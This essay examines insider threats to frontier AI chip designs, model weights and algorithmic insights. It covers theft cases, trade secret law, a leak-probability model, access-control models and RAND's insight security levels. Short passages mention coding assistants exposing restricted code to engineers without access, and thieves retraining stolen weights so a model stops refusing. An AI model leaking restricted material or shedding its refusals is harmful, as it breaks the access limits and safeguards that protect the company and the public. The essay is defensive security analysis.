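# Insider threats to frontier AI hardware and software: need-to-know access, the "reasonable measures" test for trade secrets, and the limits of both

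## Insiders and the secrets behind AI chips and models

An insider threat is the risk that a person with legitimate access to an organisation will use that access, on purpose or not, to harm it. For companies that build advanced AI, a large part of the risk is the loss of secrets. Fairly few firms design and manufacture the chips that train the largest models, join them into computing clusters and build the models. Each depends on knowledge that its competitors lack and that its engineers need to do their work. Some engineers have taken that knowledge to a rival, a supplier or a company of their own.

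### Who counts as an insider

Official definitions of an insider differ on whether the term includes people who no longer have access. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who "has or had" authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. The National Insider Threat Task Force, whose definition CISA also gives, counts any person "with authorized access". This narrower definition covers people with legitimate access to an organisation's premises, systems or information, such as employees, contractors or a supplier's repair technician with a badge. An engineer who resigns stops being an insider under it once their account closes, but CISA's wider definition still includes them because they had access and still remember what they learned.

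Careless employees can leak secrets without meaning any harm. CISA separates negligence, where someone knows the rules and ignores them, from accidents, such as mistyping an address and sending a confidential document to a competitor. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points to conference talks, poster sessions and dinners where AI researchers discuss their work with strangers and may not know which details their employer regards as secret. A skilled questioner can exploit this by steering a friendly technical conversation, a practice intelligence officers call elicitation. The report drew on 20 specialists, and those at its workshop consistently ranked human intelligence, meaning the use of people to get information, as the most serious category of threat, though this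 ranking reflects the judgement of a small group rather than a count of incidents.

Some employees take work with them when they leave for another job or start a company. The hope of a better career is enough motive, even without an intelligence service's involvement. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was founding an AI company in China while still on Google's payroll. In August 2026, a judge upheld his trade secret conviction but acquitted him of espionage, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Other employees copy nothing but remember proprietary information after they leave, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that they may not recognise it as proprietary.

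A recruited agent is an employee who works for someone outside the company. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, a RAND researcher, said that competent recruiters build a story around what the employee already believes, while companies tend to picture a stranger in an alley offering millions. Someone who thinks AI should be free to all may hear from people who seem to share that goal, and someone who wants more openness may end up talking to a person posing as a journalist. The recruiter asks for small favours at first and later uses them as blackmail. Some states threaten relatives instead. A well-resourced adversary can also plant an agent by training a strong candidate who then applies for the job. Nevo could not say how often that happens, because both sides prefer to keep such cases quiet.

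An insider may be recruited by a former coworker rather than a spy. In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison over secrets from TSMC, the chip manufacturer. Chen, a former TSMC engineer, had moved to a marketing job at the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, which sells chip-making equipment. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that he got the material from former coworkers, who still had access, to help his new employer win a supply contract for TSMC's 2-nanometre process. The ruling was open to appeal.

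Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust, quoted in Security Magazine, classes an outsider who logs in with an employee's stolen account as a "compromised" insider, although the outsider never had permission to access anything. Such cases also call for different defenses than theft by employees, since a physical security key can stop a thief who has only a password but not the employee who owns the key. Haber would also extend the word "insider" to AI agents that act with an employee's permissions. An agent is not a person with motives, but it can still leak secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe coding assistants that can read a company's whole codebase and may show restricted code to engineers who could not open it themselves.

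### Why a valid login changes the problem

Authorised access is permission to open information for work, but not to copy it elsewhere or pass it on. Insider theft is hard to deal with mostly because people can use their authorised access to copy or share information without permission.

A defender watching for outsiders looks for signs of a break-in, such as repeated wrong passwords, an unknown laptop on the network or a program that nobody installed. An insider can act without leaving any of these signs. Ding's job was to write software that made graphics processors run machine-learning work efficiently. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) states that this job entitled him to open confidential material about Google's data-centre hardware, the software platform on top of it and the models it supported. His login was valid, and opening a file was normal. The access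 log looks the same whether an engineer opens an unfamiliar design document to trace a fault, out of curiosity or in preparation for taking it.

Stolen accounts also make insider threats harder to identify. Rex Booth, head of security at the identity-software company SailPoint, said in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malice from a mistake or a hijacked account. Booth has a reason to stress this difficulty because SailPoint sells tools to address it, but the difficulty is real.

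The wrongdoing therefore begins after the insider opens the file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise treat an insider who hands material to an unauthorised party as acting "without authorization", whatever access the insider's credentials allowed. A company can respond by limiting what each person can open or by monitoring where the contents go afterwards. Monitoring works only on movements that leave a trace. An upload to a private account usually does, a photograph of a screen may not, and a conversation in a restaurant does not.

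### Chip designs, cluster software and process recipes

The chips at issue are accelerators, processors built to do the arithmetic of AI models very fast. Google designs its own, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). In the indictment, prosecutors described four main parts: a core that does most of the computing, a second core for data that consists largely of zeros, an interface to fast memory, and a link through which TPUs communicate with one another. The secrets are instruction sets, protocols, internal specifications and details of how each part works. They exist as documents, so an employee with access can upload, print or photograph them. A thief would still need engineers and a manufacturer to build the chip, but the documents save years of trial and error. A firm that doesn't intend to copy the chip can also learn from them which design choices worked.

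Google builds its supercomputers by putting several TPUs in a machine and several machines in a rack, then connecting the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one task. Layers of software manage the resources inside each chip, carry messages between chips and divide the chips among jobs. The top layer, a cluster management system, ranks the waiting tasks and assigns them to hardware. Google also buys graphics processors from another company. For those systems, the value of its own engineering lies almost wholly in the custom machines, the network cards and the software that makes thousands of purchased parts work as one computer. A competitor could buy the same processors and still lack these. The obvious way to steal this engineering is to copy source code, but design documents may be nearly as useful, because they are far shorter and a competent team can use them to write its own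 code.

Chip manufacturing has its own secrets. A foundry makes chips to other firms' designs (TSMC is the best-known example), and its recipes set out the steps that turn a silicon wafer into working chips, with the machine settings for each. In a Korean case about memory chips, prosecutors in Seoul allege that a researcher who was leaving Samsung for the Chinese memory maker CXMT copied out hundreds of process steps by hand, including equipment specifications, the order of operations and ways to raise the share of chips that work, according to a news report carried by 96.3 Jack FM. The notes covered more than 600 steps, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Samsung engineer accused of giving 10nm DRAM data to China's CXMT*, down to gas-flow ratios and the settings for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that carries the circuit pattern. Samsung had spent five years refining those steps.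 If the allegation is right, software that monitors file transfers would not have caught the copying, because no files were transferred. Chen used similarly simple methods in the Taiwanese case, photographing and copying material and then passing it along, as WOKV reported.

### Model weights and algorithmic insights

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, called them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. Anyone with suitable hardware and the files that store the weights can run the model. Nevo gave estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023, and costs were then rising quickly. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief therefore avoids almost all of the expense, escapes the developer's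 monitoring, and can retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or design knowledge that materially improves AI systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the term to model design, training methods, adjustments made after the main training run, and ways of running a finished model more cheaply. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement each year.

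Model weights are bulky, which helps a developer protect them. It can keep them on a few servers and off every laptop. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, requires two people to approve access to weights and has begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, so that a large transfer stands out or takes too long. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which would take about nine days to transfer at ten megabits per second. A two-page note on how the engineers trained the model would take a fraction of a second, and someone who has read it can pass on the idea in conversation. Anthropic introduced these limits in 2025 as preliminary and listed protection against more sophisticated insiders among the areas it still had to improve.

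Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their workshop thought that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. By contrast, a complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody memorises. The same insight often exists as code, in an internal document and in its inventors' memories, so locking the repository protects only the code. A model's weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to produce it. RAND's catalogue of 44 attack methods includes six added specifically for insights, and five of those rely on what people say, remember or leave visible on a screen.

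Stolen weights give a thief one working model at once, whereas a stolen insight has to be built into a model before it is of use. A recipient without chips, data and able engineers may get little from it, but one who has them can apply it to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had obtained the method before its publication could have made each of their own models more useful from then on.

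### Trade secrets, and two separate questions

Companies protect most of these assets as trade secrets, which, unlike patents, require no application or public description. Under US federal law, information is a trade secret only if it is not generally known, it has economic value because others do not know it, and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A person is liable only for misappropriating the secret, which means acquiring, disclosing or using it by improper means or in breach of a duty. An engineer who opens a chip specification for work has not misappropriated it, but sending it to a future employer would usually breach the duty that came with access.

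The third condition makes it easy to confuse whether a company's protection was legally adequate with whether it makes theft hard. A court judges legal adequacy after the event by looking at the precautions the owner took, and the fact that someone got past them does not settle the matter. How hard theft is depends on the asset and on who wants it. RAND's five security levels, for instance, each assume a more capable adversary than the last.

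How much a precaution helps in court can differ greatly from how well it protects the secret in practice. A signed confidentiality agreement is useful evidence that the owner treated the information as secret and that the employee knew it, but it doesn't physically stop the employee from copying the information. Three founders who share a technique only among themselves, with no contract or written record, might keep it safe for years and still struggle to show a court what measures they had taken.

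## Why wide internal access raises the risk of theft

A company that lets most of its staff open its chip designs has more employees who could steal them and more accounts through which an outsider could reach them. More copies also end up outside the main repository, and someone who opens a file to steal it is less likely to look suspicious. Companies accept these risks partly because engineers solve problems faster when they can read each other's work.

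Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the risk of theft or leakage generally rises with the number of employees and contractors who work with an insight. This rule is based on expert judgement, and they don't quantify how fast the risk grows. A small calculation illustrates the growth and shows which assumptions matter most.

### A simple model of exposure

Suppose n people can open a document, and each independently has probability p of leaking it in a given year. Each person keeps the secret with probability 1 − p, so all of them keep it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak in the year is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) uses the same expression for the yearly rate at which conspiracies come to light, since a single leak is enough there too. The paper applies it to test whether thousands of people could have kept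 quiet about a faked Moon landing.

If p is 0.00001, or one in 100,000, and n is 160,000, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 80%. With 200 people it is 0.2%. The larger n is the number of Google employees who could open many of the documents in the Ding case, according to defence arguments reported in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The values of p here and below are invented, so the results illustrate the model and are not estimates of the risk at Google or anywhere else.

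A modest cut in access lowers the risk less than proportionally. Halving the list to 80,000 people brings the risk down from 80% to 55%, because the model predicts more than one leak a year before the cut and the company has to prevent all of them. Cutting the list to 16,000 brings the risk to 15%. Below that, the risk falls almost in proportion to the number of people with access.

### The people who use the secret every day

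Some people are more likely to leak than others. Engineers who work with a secret daily know which documents matter and can explain them to a new employer, so recruiters look for them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe adversaries who track particular employees and approach them at research events, which is practical because the community of frontier AI researchers is fairly small.

Suppose 200 people use the secret every day and each has a p of 0.001, a hundred times everyone else's. The chance that at least one of them steals it is about 18% a year. Adding the other 159,800 employees at the old rate raises that chance to about 83%.

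| Who can open the documents | Yearly chance that each person leaks | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 160,000 people, all alike | 0.00001 | 80% |
| 200 people, all alike | 0.00001 | 0.2% |
| 200 daily users | 0.001 | 18% |
| 200 daily users and 159,800 others | 0.001 and 0.00001 | 83% |

Restricting access to the daily users cuts the risk from 83% to 18%. The remaining 18% comes from people who need the secret to do their jobs, so the company can't remove it by taking away their access. The Stanford scholar Scott Sagan has argued that insider threats may be unlikely on any given day but become highly likely over time (Stanford, 2017). At 18% a year, the chance of at least one leak within five years is 63%.

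Shrinking the core group further is often hard. New training methods tend to need wide access within a research team, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, and many techniques must also reach the engineers and IT staff who implement them.

Narrow access could also increase the pressure on those who keep it, because a recruiter who could once have approached almost any employee would now have to target one of the 200. If that doubled their p to 0.002, the yearly risk would be 33%. Their p would have to rise about ninefold to bring the risk back to its level under open access.

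### Employees who never look

Most of the other 159,800 employees will never open the documents. If only 1% of them ever would, and the rest pose no risk, the total risk under open access is about 19%, and restricting access to the core group lowers it by roughly one percentage point. The case for cutting access therefore depends heavily on how likely these other employees are to leak, which nobody has measured well.

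p is hard to measure, as Grimes's own estimates show. He worked backwards from three exposed secrets: the PRISM surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and unsound forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and spread that chance across the institution's staff. The NSA's 30,000 employees and six years of secrecy gave a p of about 0.000004. The FBI's 500 forensic staff, also over six years, gave about 0.000245, roughly 60 times higher.

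Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes counted whole institutions instead of the people who could have found out, and that his sample of three very different secrets, all exposed, is biased. Counting too many people makes the estimate of p too low, while using only exposed secrets makes it too high. Grimes acknowledged both problems. Which error is larger is unknown, because nobody knows how many similar secrets never came out. The illustrative p of 0.00001 falls within Grimes's range, but this is little evidence that the value is right.

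The three cases give one reason not to ignore employees outside the core group. Hagen, following the philosopher M Dentith, notes that none of the people who exposed these secrets had taken part in what they revealed. They found out because they worked inside the institution. Whistleblowers act from different motives than engineers who steal for gain, so the cases are little help in estimating how often theft happens. But they show that someone with access can leak work they had no role in. An employee who has never opened a chip specification may also start looking at them once a rival firm makes an offer.

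### When one leak affects another

The formula treats each person's decision as independent, but one round of layoffs can turn many employees against a company at once, and one thief can recruit others, as Chen did with former coworkers at TSMC. Leaks then come in clusters. If the 160,000 people in the first example acted in groups of ten, with either all ten leaking or none, the chance of at least one leak would fall from 80% to 15%, though each leak would involve ten people. The formula can therefore overstate the chance of a leak when people act in groups. But if thieves persuade colleagues who would otherwise have stayed honest, p rises.

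The size of the group can affect p too. Sagan argued that adding guards at nuclear sites can reduce security because guards influence one another, for instance when each leaves the work to the rest. A simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three reasons. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) added that a site that hires in a hurry may check backgrounds less carefully and so let in an attacker. He cited some evidence, partly from interviews with guards, that rushed expansion after September 2001 had weakened guard forces at US nuclear plants. Similarly, a company can't vet 160,000 people on an access list as closely as it could vet 200.

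Bunn also saw advantages in numbers. With a larger guard force, a facility can require two people to be present for critical tasks, and a force of 20 can withstand one traitor where a force of five might not. The second advantage doesn't carry over to secrets, because once one engineer has taken a copy, the other 19 can't undo the theft.

### Stolen accounts and stray copies

An outsider who takes over an employee's account can open whatever that employee can open, so p has to include the risk from stolen logins as well as from disloyal employees. If the yearly chance that an intruder hijacks a given account and uses it to take the documents is also one in 100,000, p doubles, and the 80% in the first example rises to 96%.

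A stolen account is in some ways a harder problem than a disloyal employee. The intruder doesn't need to find anyone with a grudge or a rival job offer, and vetting doesn't help much when the account's owner is loyal. Attackers can also try thousands of employees with little effort until one makes a mistake. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), researchers sent simulated phishing emails to 14,733 employees over 15 months. About 32% clicked on at least one link or attachment, and 25% took an action that the researchers classed as dangerous. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) found that at least 35.5% of more than 1,300 employees fell for a simulated attempt at least once, although training with immediate feedback cut susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months. A click does not necessarily give the attacker an account, especially where staff log in with physical security keys. But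 a company with enough accounts should expect to lose control of some.

How much an intruder gains depends on what the compromised account can open. If all 160,000 employees can read the chip documents, any account gives access to them, but if only 200 can, a randomly chosen account has a 1 in 800 chance of doing so. A capable attacker will target those 200, but must first find out who they are, and the company can more easily require stronger login checks for so few people.

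Software flaws have overtaken stolen logins as the most common way into a company's network in the latest annual breach report from the telecoms company Verizon, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords* (2026) gives the shares as 31% and 13% of breaches. Employees' permissions remain just as important. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that attackers often break in some other way and then collect credentials to get further, and that a single set may open several stores of algorithmic insights.

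Wide access also leads to more copies. Researchers keep code and notebooks on their own devices, send documents as attachments, paste details into chats and leave old branches of code behind. These copies may be less well protected than the original, and removing someone's access to the main repository does not delete the copies they have already saved. Most copies probably come from people who use the material, though, so taking permissions away from employees who never open it will do little to reduce the number of copies.

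### Noticing an unusual request

With a short access list, the system refuses anyone who isn't on it, and security staff can ask why that person tried. When everyone is on the list, staff can detect theft only from how people behave, which is hard. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) explains that harmful acts by insiders are rare, intermittent and surrounded by large volumes of normal activity. *RMSL* (2025), a paper on detection methods, gives the blurred line between normal and abnormal behaviour as one cause of both false alarms and missed thefts.

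False alarms become a serious problem as the number of people with access grows. Using the figures from the last row of the table, software that flagged every thief but also 1% of honest employees each year would produce about 1,600 false alarms a year under open access and catch an expected 1.8 thieves, or one thief in roughly 900 alerts. If only the 200 daily users were on the access list, it would produce two false alarms a year and catch an expected 0.2 thieves, or one thief in 11 alerts. Real detection software is much less accurate at catching thieves, and *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI in cybersecurity, reports that such systems still produce far more false alarms than analysts can review.

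A short access list does less to expose thieves who are on it, because opening the documents is part of their job. The list also has to fit the work people do. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital whose staff could override the normal limits on patient records when they needed to. Staff used the override so often, and gave such uninformative reasons, that improper access was hard to tell from routine access and nobody could feasibly check the huge log for misuse.

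## How need-to-know access controls work

Need-to-know is the rule that a person may see information only if a current task requires it. Least privilege extends this idea to software and actions by giving each person, program or account only the permissions its task requires. A company applies these rules by dividing its secrets into compartments, which are defined bodies of information, each with its own list of authorised people and its own rules for moving material in or out. Someone has to decide who belongs on each list, and software has to block everyone else.

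### Permission by role, project, time and approval

The simplest control is a list, attached to each file, of the people who may open it. The file's owner draws up the list before anyone asks for the file, and it stands until the owner changes it. The *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, published in 2014 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that people accumulate permissions when owners fail to remove old ones. An engineer who has worked on four chips may still be able to open the documents for all of them.

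Role-based access control replaces these lists with permissions tied to jobs. An administrator decides what access a job such as memory-interface engineer gives, then assigns people to it. When an engineer changes jobs, the administrator changes their role once to update their access everywhere. But a role is a coarse measure of need, because two engineers with the same job may work on different chips.

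Attribute-based access control (ABAC) checks several facts each time someone requests access, such as the person's project, the file's sensitivity, the condition of the laptop, the time and the location. When an engineer tries to open a chip specification, the component guarding the file holds the request while another component gathers the relevant facts and checks them against the company's policy. If the engineer belongs to the chip project, is using an encrypted company laptop and is in the design office, the file opens. If the engineer leaves the project on Friday, the same request fails on Monday, even though nobody has edited the file's permissions.

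ABAC is only as strict as its policy. NIST presents it partly as a way to share information more widely, because a policy can admit people the file's owner doesn't know of. A policy that admits every engineer in the company is easy to write and leaves the documents almost as exposed as before, so need-to-know access depends on someone keeping the project assignments narrow and up to date.

Time limits suit intermittent needs for access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend them for the administrators who run the systems that hold secrets. An administrator requests extra privileges and gives a reason, such as a repair ticket. The system grants the privileges for that task, records how the administrator uses them and withdraws them when the time limit expires. The rest of the time, the administrator works from an ordinary account, so a stolen login usually won't give a thief the extra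 privileges.

For the most sensitive material, a system can require two authorised people to act together. Software can enforce this by encrypting the files and splitting the key into, say, three shares, any two of which unlock them. No single holder can then decrypt the files, and the company can still open them when one holder is ill.

In the earlier example of 200 daily users, the chance that at least one leaks the secret in a year is 18%, but the chance that at least two do is 1.7%. Two-person access would bring the risk close to the lower figure only if the second person supervised everything the first did with the material. Approval from an honest colleague isn't enough, because an engineer who opens a document for a good reason still remembers what it said and could leak it later.

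### Bell and LaPadula's rule

When owners set the permissions on their own files, they can't control what happens to copies. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, gives the example of Tom, who lets Dick read a private file but wants to keep it from Harry. Dick copies the text into a new file, which he owns, so he can let Harry read it.

Military computer systems addressed this with labels that ordinary users cannot change. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, gave the rule its formal version. Every person and every file has a level, such as secret or top secret, and a set of need-to-know categories, for which they suggest project numbers. These categories play the part of compartments. A person may open a file only if both of these conditions hold:

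level(person) ≥ level(file)

compartments(person) ⊇ compartments(file)

The symbol ⊇ means that the person's set contains everything in the file's set.

Suppose a company is designing two chips, Heron and Kestrel, and uses three levels: internal, restricted and highly restricted. Ana is a senior Heron engineer, Ben works on Kestrel, Carla works on both, and Dev is a senior manager who works on neither.

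| File and its label | Ana (highly restricted; Heron) | Ben (restricted; Kestrel) | Carla (restricted; Heron, Kestrel) | Dev (highly restricted; none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office coding guide (internal; none) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heron memory specification (restricted; Heron) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Kestrel link protocol (restricted; Kestrel) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comparison of the two chips (restricted; Heron, Kestrel) | No | No | Yes | No |
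| Heron final layout (highly restricted; Heron) | Yes | No | No | No |

Dev has the highest clearance, but that alone doesn't give him access to either chip, so he can open only the coding guide. Carla belongs to both projects, but her clearance is too low for her to open Heron's final layout.

A document that combines material from two sources, like the comparison document, takes the higher of their two levels and the compartments of both, as Sandhu explains. If Carla pastes a page of the Heron specification into a document about Kestrel, neither Ana nor Ben can open that document, although each already knows part of what it contains. The number of possible labels grows quickly with more levels and compartments. Three levels and two compartments allow 12 labels, while four levels and eight compartments allow 1,024. Sandhu describes one scheme based on military practice that used only 21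 of those 1,024.

Bell and LaPadula proved that a system following the rule stays secure, meaning that nobody ever has a file open in violation of the rule. They assumed that the system starts in a secure state, that labels never change, and that the system grants new access only when both conditions hold. Every open file was either already open a step earlier, when the rule allowed it, or passed the test when someone opened it, so by induction no forbidden access ever occurs.

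Bell and LaPadula extended the proof to cover some changes of label. The system can raise a person's clearance, add to their compartments, lower a file's level or remove a compartment from it, because none of these changes can make a permitted access forbidden. Taking access away is harder, because if Carla leaves the Kestrel project while she has the link protocol open, the system breaks its own rule unless it also closes the file. They left such cases for later work and suspected they would raise severe questions about whether the system was workable. In Multics, an early shared operating system, changing a label after it was set required special privilege, according to *Multics Security Model*, but a company that reassigns engineers every few months needs to change labels routinely.

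The proof also doesn't show that a system is useful. Bell and LaPadula acknowledged that a system that never let anyone open anything would meet its conditions.

To stop the copying in Tom's case, the model needs a rule for writing as well as reading. A program may write only to files whose label is at least as high as its own and includes all of its compartments. If Ana's text editor runs with her Heron label, every file it creates must carry the Heron label too, so Ben can't open any of them.

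Sandhu points out that the writing rule applies to programs, not to people. The model is designed for users who can be trusted not to leak, but whose programs might contain hidden code that copies files without their knowledge. It therefore protects the company from a corrupted text editor on Ana's computer. If Ana herself is dishonest, labels still limit her access to Heron, but they do little to stop her from leaking it.

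The writing rule is more useful for AI coding assistants that can read a company's whole codebase. An assistant with access to both chips would have to label its answers with both compartments, so only Carla could read them. Using a separate assistant for each project avoids the problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly recommend keeping models trained on sensitive internal documents within the same security boundary as the documents.

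### Brewer and Nash's rule

Bell and LaPadula's labels record what a person may read, but not what that person has already read. That history matters in finance, where an analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans should not then advise its rival. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this practice into a formal rule.

Some need-to-know systems sort files by company and group competing companies into conflict classes. A new analyst may open any company's files, but after that can't open files about that company's competitors. An analyst who starts with Oil Company A can still read about Bank A, which is in a different class, but not about Oil Company B. If the analyst had started with Oil Company B, the system would have blocked Oil Company A's files instead. The system enforces this rule using a table with a row for each person and a column for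 each file, where it marks every file that a person has opened.

Brewer and Nash show why this history is necessary with the example of an analyst who falls ill. Managers want a colleague to take over the analyst's files. Under Bell and LaPadula's model, they could change the colleague's compartments, but they couldn't tell from the labels whether the colleague had already read a competitor's files. If so, the colleague would end up knowing both companies' secrets.

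The rule works only if a firm has at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict class. It may need more, because analysts choose freely which companies to cover. If five analysts cover five carmakers and all five also choose Oil Company A, nobody can open the files on Oil Company B.

Brewer and Nash argued that Bell and LaPadula's model could not represent both the free choice and the restriction that follows from it. Sandhu (1992) responded in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* with a version that uses ordered labels. For a company protecting chip designs, the choice of formal model matters less than whether anyone keeps the access history and checks it before granting access.

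In the chip industry, Brewer and Nash's rule would apply most directly to a contractor that tests designs for competing firms. A single company that wants no engineer to know a whole training method could also use the rule, by treating parts of its own work as if they were competitors. Under Bell and LaPadula's rule, a manager could assign an engineer to the data compartment for six months and then to the optimisation compartment for another six. The engineer would never have access to both at once, but would know both by the end of the year. Brewer and Nash's rule would prohibit the second assignment.

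### Five levels of separation

Each of these models describes a single rule, but a company has to choose a whole set of protections. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed five insight security levels (ISLs) for algorithmic insights. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it and is meant to stop an adversary with a given amount of staff, time and money. The levels are based on expert judgement, and each company decides which level to apply to each insight.

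| Level | Adversary | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateur hackers | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| ISL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, in standard operations | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
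| ISL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

ISL3 is the first level that covers insiders. A lone employee has far fewer resources than ten professional hackers but starts with access to the secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues group the two together because defending against either takes a comparable investment. A company that has reached only ISL2 may be well protected against opportunistic hackers, but reaching that level does not mean it can stop a determined employee.

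ISL1 consists of basic security, such as intrusion detection software, and has no compartments. At ISL2, managers share sensitive research only with the teams that need it, and anyone who wants to share it more widely must justify it. This practice is informal and depends on managers' discipline, although role-based permissions support it.

At ISL3, the company writes down its compartments. Each compartment has a codeword that doesn't hint at its contents, and the key linking codewords to contents is also secret. Each compartment also has a list of authorised people, who sign a confidentiality agreement specific to that compartment. The login system enforces the list, so removing a name ends that person's access on every connected system. Software logs transfers between compartments. The framework's summary table places the lists at ISL2, but its detailed appendices place them at ISL3.

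At ISL4 each compartment has its own encryption keys, so stealing one compartment's keys does not help a thief decrypt another's files. The operating system also keeps compartments apart, so even an administrator with full privileges in one cannot read files in another or inspect its running programs. Companies remove shared databases where they can, and independent testers look for gaps in each boundary. A spy who gets hired should be able to reach at most one body of secrets.

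ISL5 adds physical separation. The most sensitive compartments occupy separate, shielded facilities with no outside network connection, and their equipment comes through different suppliers. Staff work in only one compartment or a closely related set, and moving to another requires a formal review and, where appropriate, a cooling-off period. These rules reflect a concern similar to Brewer and Nash's about what people already know, though a cooling-off period helps only with knowledge that goes out of date. The measures would greatly restrict ordinary research, yet Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that one "could plausibly" claim ISL5 would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

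### One question about a training recipe

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary AI company. Its training team has developed a recipe that achieves a given performance with much less computing power than competitors need. A researcher on the data team is deciding which data to prioritise. She needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data, but not the recipe itself. The table shows what she would receive and what a thief who had taken over her account could reach.

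| Protection | What the researcher receives | What a thief with her account can reach |
|---|---|---|
| No compartments, weak basic security | The full recipe, pasted into a chat channel and saved on her laptop | The full recipe |
| ISL1 | The full recipe, which she reads in the training team's files | The full recipe and every other team's insights |
| ISL2 | A summary of how efficiency varies with the data | Her own team's files and the summary |
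| ISL3 | A summary checked to exclude the recipe's techniques | Her own team's files and the summary |
| ISL4 | The same kind of summary, with a marker unique to her copy | Her own team's files and the summary |
| ISL5 | The same kind of summary, delivered by hand on a storage device | Her own team's files and the summary, but with no way in from an outside network |

The biggest improvement comes between ISL1 and ISL2, when the training team stops leaving its files open to everyone. This step doesn't require codewords or special encryption. The researcher asks her manager, the manager asks the head of the training team, and the head sends a summary. A thief who has only her account gets roughly the same material at ISL2 and every level above it.

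The higher levels guard against mistakes and larger break-ins. At ISL2, the head of the training team could send the full recipe by mistake or to save time, and software would not necessarily prevent it. At ISL3, the recipe is in a compartment called ALPINE and the researcher works in another called SUMMIT. An ALPINE researcher prepares the summary, the ALPINE owner authorises the transfer, and the summary passes through a logged channel. The monitoring software raises an alert because nothing has moved from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. One such alert is harmless, but an account that requested material from several compartments in turn would stand out.

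ISL4 protects the recipe even if a thief takes over the data team's whole computer system. Two authorised ALPINE staff must approve the transfer of the summary to SUMMIT, and a dedicated system re-encrypts it with SUMMIT's keys. A thief who controlled SUMMIT's servers could therefore read the summary stored there but could not decrypt ALPINE's files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues overlook the summary when they say that the thief would learn nothing about ALPINE.

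At ISL5 the researcher doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who know where to send it but are not cleared for its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a storage device under a two-person rule. A spy who wanted both compartments' secrets would have to recruit someone in each or break into two facilities.

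Every version from ISL2 upwards relies on someone's ability to write a safe summary. In Bell and LaPadula's terms, the summary moves information out of ALPINE and relabels it so that SUMMIT staff can read it, which the writing rule would normally forbid. Sandhu notes that designers usually treat such sanitised transfers as an exception to the model. Brewer and Nash also allow sanitised information to move freely, but warn that sanitising fails if a reader can work backwards to the source. For example, a skilled researcher might learn something about a training recipe from a detailed account of which data make it efficient. Encryption and access lists cannot determine how much detail is safe, so whoever writes the summary has to judge.

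The scenario is about someone outside the training team. A member of that team can read the recipe at ISL3 because the job requires it. The rule against opening the most sensitive material alone starts only at ISL4. Below that level, protection against the team's own members depends mainly on controlling and recording what they do with the files.

### Monitoring and marking

Data loss prevention (DLP) software monitors the channels through which sensitive data can leave a company's systems. It logs or flags transfers, and can block suspicious ones or hold them for review. To do this well, it has to recognise which files are sensitive, and compartment labels help it do so.

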